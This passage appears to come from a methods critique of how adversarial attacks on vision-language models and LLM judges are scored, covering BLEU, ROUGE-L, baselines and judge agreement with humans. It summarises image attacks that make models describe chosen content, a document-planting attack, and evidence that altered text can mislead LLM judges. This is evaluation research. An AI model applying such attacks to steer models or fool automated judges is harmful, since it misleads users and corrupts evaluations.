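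At 0.005, ROUGE-L precision is 0.205 and recall only 0.005, so the attacked answers that still shared words with the clean ones were typically about a fortieth as long. This too suggests that much of SSGRA's success on Qwen2.5-VL consists of answers that break off or never start. Such failures are serious, but a user would notice them at once, unlike a fluent description of something that isn't there. SSGRA also produced fluent false descriptions on LLaVA-1.5, which described an unrelated car crash when shown a picture of an ambulance.

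Empty answers may also affect which older attack looks best on LLaVA-1.5. At 0.005, EGA looks better than BSA on BERTScore (0.875 against 0.884), but worse on ROUGE-L (0.336 against 0.291). The spread of EGA's BERTScores is consistent with two empty answers in 100. Without them, its average would be about 0.89, and BSA would look better on both metrics.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues don't report how similar a model's answers are across clean runs, or say whether the models sampled their answers. This matters most for the weaker attacks. On Qwen2.5-VL, the ROUGE-L for the DRA attack only fell from 0.551 at the smallest pixel limit to 0.501 at the largest, which was two and a half times as high. If two clean answers also score about 0.55, DRA did almost nothing, but if they score 1, it changed nearly half the wording. Comparisons between attacks on the same model are safer because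 they share a baseline.

An answer may change in wording and still be correct. In the printed example for Qwen2.5-VL, the older attacks mostly left a correct description of a coastal scene, although their average ROUGE-L at that pixel limit was only 0.24 to 0.54. The test images came from ImageNet, which labels each image with its main object, so one could also have checked whether the answer still named that object.

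### Image captioning and an early baseline

Output scores for attacked images date back to at least 2017, when *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attacked a captioning model by altering its input image. The attack, Show-and-Fool, used the hinge loss and the mask against keyword collision that Seq2Sick later used on text. Its formula exempts each keyword from its own mask, which is necessary for the mask to work.

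In the main test, the model had to produce a chosen caption word for word, and it did so for 95.8% of the images. Checking for an exact match doesn't require BLEU. Chen and colleagues used BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR to show that the captions from failed attacks were still close to the target, and to evaluate attacks transferred to a second captioning model.

For the transfer test, they also scored the two models' captions of the same unaltered images against each other. This is close to a clean-against-clean baseline, but it compares two models instead of two runs of one model. The table shows their results for the strongest setting. BLEU-1 counts only single words, and BLEU-4 is the usual version.

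| Captions compared | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model: altered image against original image | 0.339 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
| Second model's caption of altered image against target caption | 0.534 | 0.245 | 0.232 |
| Both models' captions of the same original image | 0.649 | 0.352 | 0.300 |

The transferred captions match the target with a BLEU-4 of 0.245, while the two models reach only 0.352 when they describe the same unaltered photo. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining mismatch with the target comes mostly from differences between the models. This is more convincing by BLEU-1, where the transferred captions reach 82% of the unaltered-photo baseline, than by BLEU-4, where they reach 70%.

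In one example, the target caption was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" and the second model wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air". No three-word sequence matches, so plain BLEU-4 is zero, although both captions describe a man on a surfboard. ROUGE-L, calculated without the full stops, is 0.56.

Later captioning attacks used these metrics similarly. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) counts an attack as successful if the caption's METEOR score against the target passes a threshold, such as 0.15. Almost 94% of the captions that failed still contained at least one of the target's keywords.

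### Where BLEU survives

BLEU is still common in captioning attacks, where standard image collections come with human captions. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports BLEU-4 alongside METEOR, ROUGE and two metrics made for captions, CIDEr and SPICE. These scores need to be compared with the model's scores before the attack, which can already be low. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), the captioning model BLIP-2 had a BLEU-4 of 0.37 on one collection and 0.29 on another before any attack.

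Defenders also use BLEU. In *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a language model looked for adversarial changes in a text, repaired them and explained the repair. GPT-3.5 then classified the repaired text. The defense lowered one attack's success rate from an average of 37.3% to 24.2% across three short-text tasks, and from 38.7% to 30.1% on IMDB film reviews, which are much longer.

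Guan and colleagues used BLEU to check that the repair kept the content. They compared the repaired input with the input before the attack, without using GPT-3.5's answers. They averaged the scores for single words and word pairs, and counted only texts that the defense had successfully protected. The results were between 0.81 and 0.89 for the short texts and 0.6195 for the film reviews.

The baseline, which is the score of the attacked text before repair, is missing here too. In one example, the attack misspelled "girl" as "gurl" in a 13-word sentence. The attacked sentence already scores about 0.9 against the original, as high as the best average for repaired texts. A high score after repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair helped.

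A good repair can even lower the BLEU score. In another example, the attack added "unfortunately" to the end of a favorable film review written entirely in lower case. ExplainableGuard removed the word but also capitalized "Sam Mendes" and "Oscar". If the original was the same sentence without "unfortunately", the attacked version scores about 0.9. The repaired version scores about 0.7 if BLEU is case-sensitive, which the paper doesn't specify.

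Guan and colleagues take the score of 0.6195 as a sign that the repaired film reviews kept their core meaning. A text with one isolated word in four changed would score about the same, and whether it kept its meaning would depend on which words changed. In the printed review, the repair changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie", a guess at the reviewer's original wording based on the rest of the text, which was favorable.

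### Language models as judges

Many recent studies use another language model to compare the outputs. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) altered images so that 15 vision-language models would describe a different, chosen image. Each model captioned the altered image and the chosen one, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating was above 0.5.

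Other papers use much the same procedure with different thresholds. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) requires at least 0.5, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) requires 0.3. Their success rates are therefore not comparable.

The first of these two papers includes its instructions to GPT-4o, which are to give a high rating if both captions have the same main subject. Extra details don't count against a caption unless they contradict the other one. A judge with these instructions should accept paraphrases that BLEU would reject, but it may also give a high rating to an attack that got the subject right and most of the scene wrong. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing against known correct answers where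 they exist, because the model's own caption of an image may be wrong.

Paschali and colleagues replaced terms in radiology reports with others that change the meaning, such as "mild" with "severe", and had six language models summarize the reports for patients. A correct summary has to change along with the report, so an unchanged summary is a failure in this test. GPT-5, acting as the judge, first listed the findings in both versions of the report and then checked whether the new summary reflected the edits.

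The best summarizer, GPT-5-mini, fully reflected the edits in about 40% of cases and partly in another 42%. It missed 23.7% of the changes to anatomical terms and 22.3% of those to how certain a diagnosis was. Each query ran only once, at a temperature of 0.8 or 1.0, so a second summary of the same report might have included some of the missing details, and the judge might have rated the same summary differently a second time.

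### Agreement between judges and people

Two radiologists rated 105 of the summaries in Paschali and colleagues' study, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Macro-F1, which gives rare and common ratings equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 to 0.56 between the judge and the radiologists and 0.53 between the two radiologists. At this level of agreement, a single rating from any of the three is weak evidence about a particular summary.

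The judge and human annotators agree more often when the judge only has to recognize a known answer. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack that plants misleading documents among those a language model consults. Its judge and human annotators agreed in 96.4% of cases on whether the model still gave the correct answer.

Judges that choose the better of two texts can be less reliable when the texts are close in quality. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) compared three judges with thirteen listeners on descriptions of how people speak. The judges' combined verdict matched the listeners' majority in 85.9% of all pairs but only 73.3% of near-ties. None of these descriptions came from an attack. If the pattern holds for attacked text, judges will be least reliable for attacks that change an answer slightly.

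The result also depends on which people the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one model rate 1,600 ordinary summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had already rated. Its ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' own ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better, so a weak judge doesn't explain the gap. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the others', so they weren't answering at random either. The crowdworkers' ratings mostly depended on which article a summary was about, while the experts' also reflected which system had written it. A paper that validates its judge against "human ratings" should therefore specify whose ratings they were.

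Judges can also be too lenient. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and a smaller version accepted more verbs as descriptions of an image than human annotators did. Such leniency would make an untargeted attack look weaker than it is and a targeted one look stronger.

Altered text can mislead the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judges against such manipulation and found no model family that was consistently robust to it. The risk is small in the captioning attacks, where GPT-4o is given two captions but not the altered image. It is greater when the judge reads the attacked text, as GPT-5 did with the radiology reports. However, those edits came from a fixed list of terms, and nobody had searched for wording that would mislead the judge.
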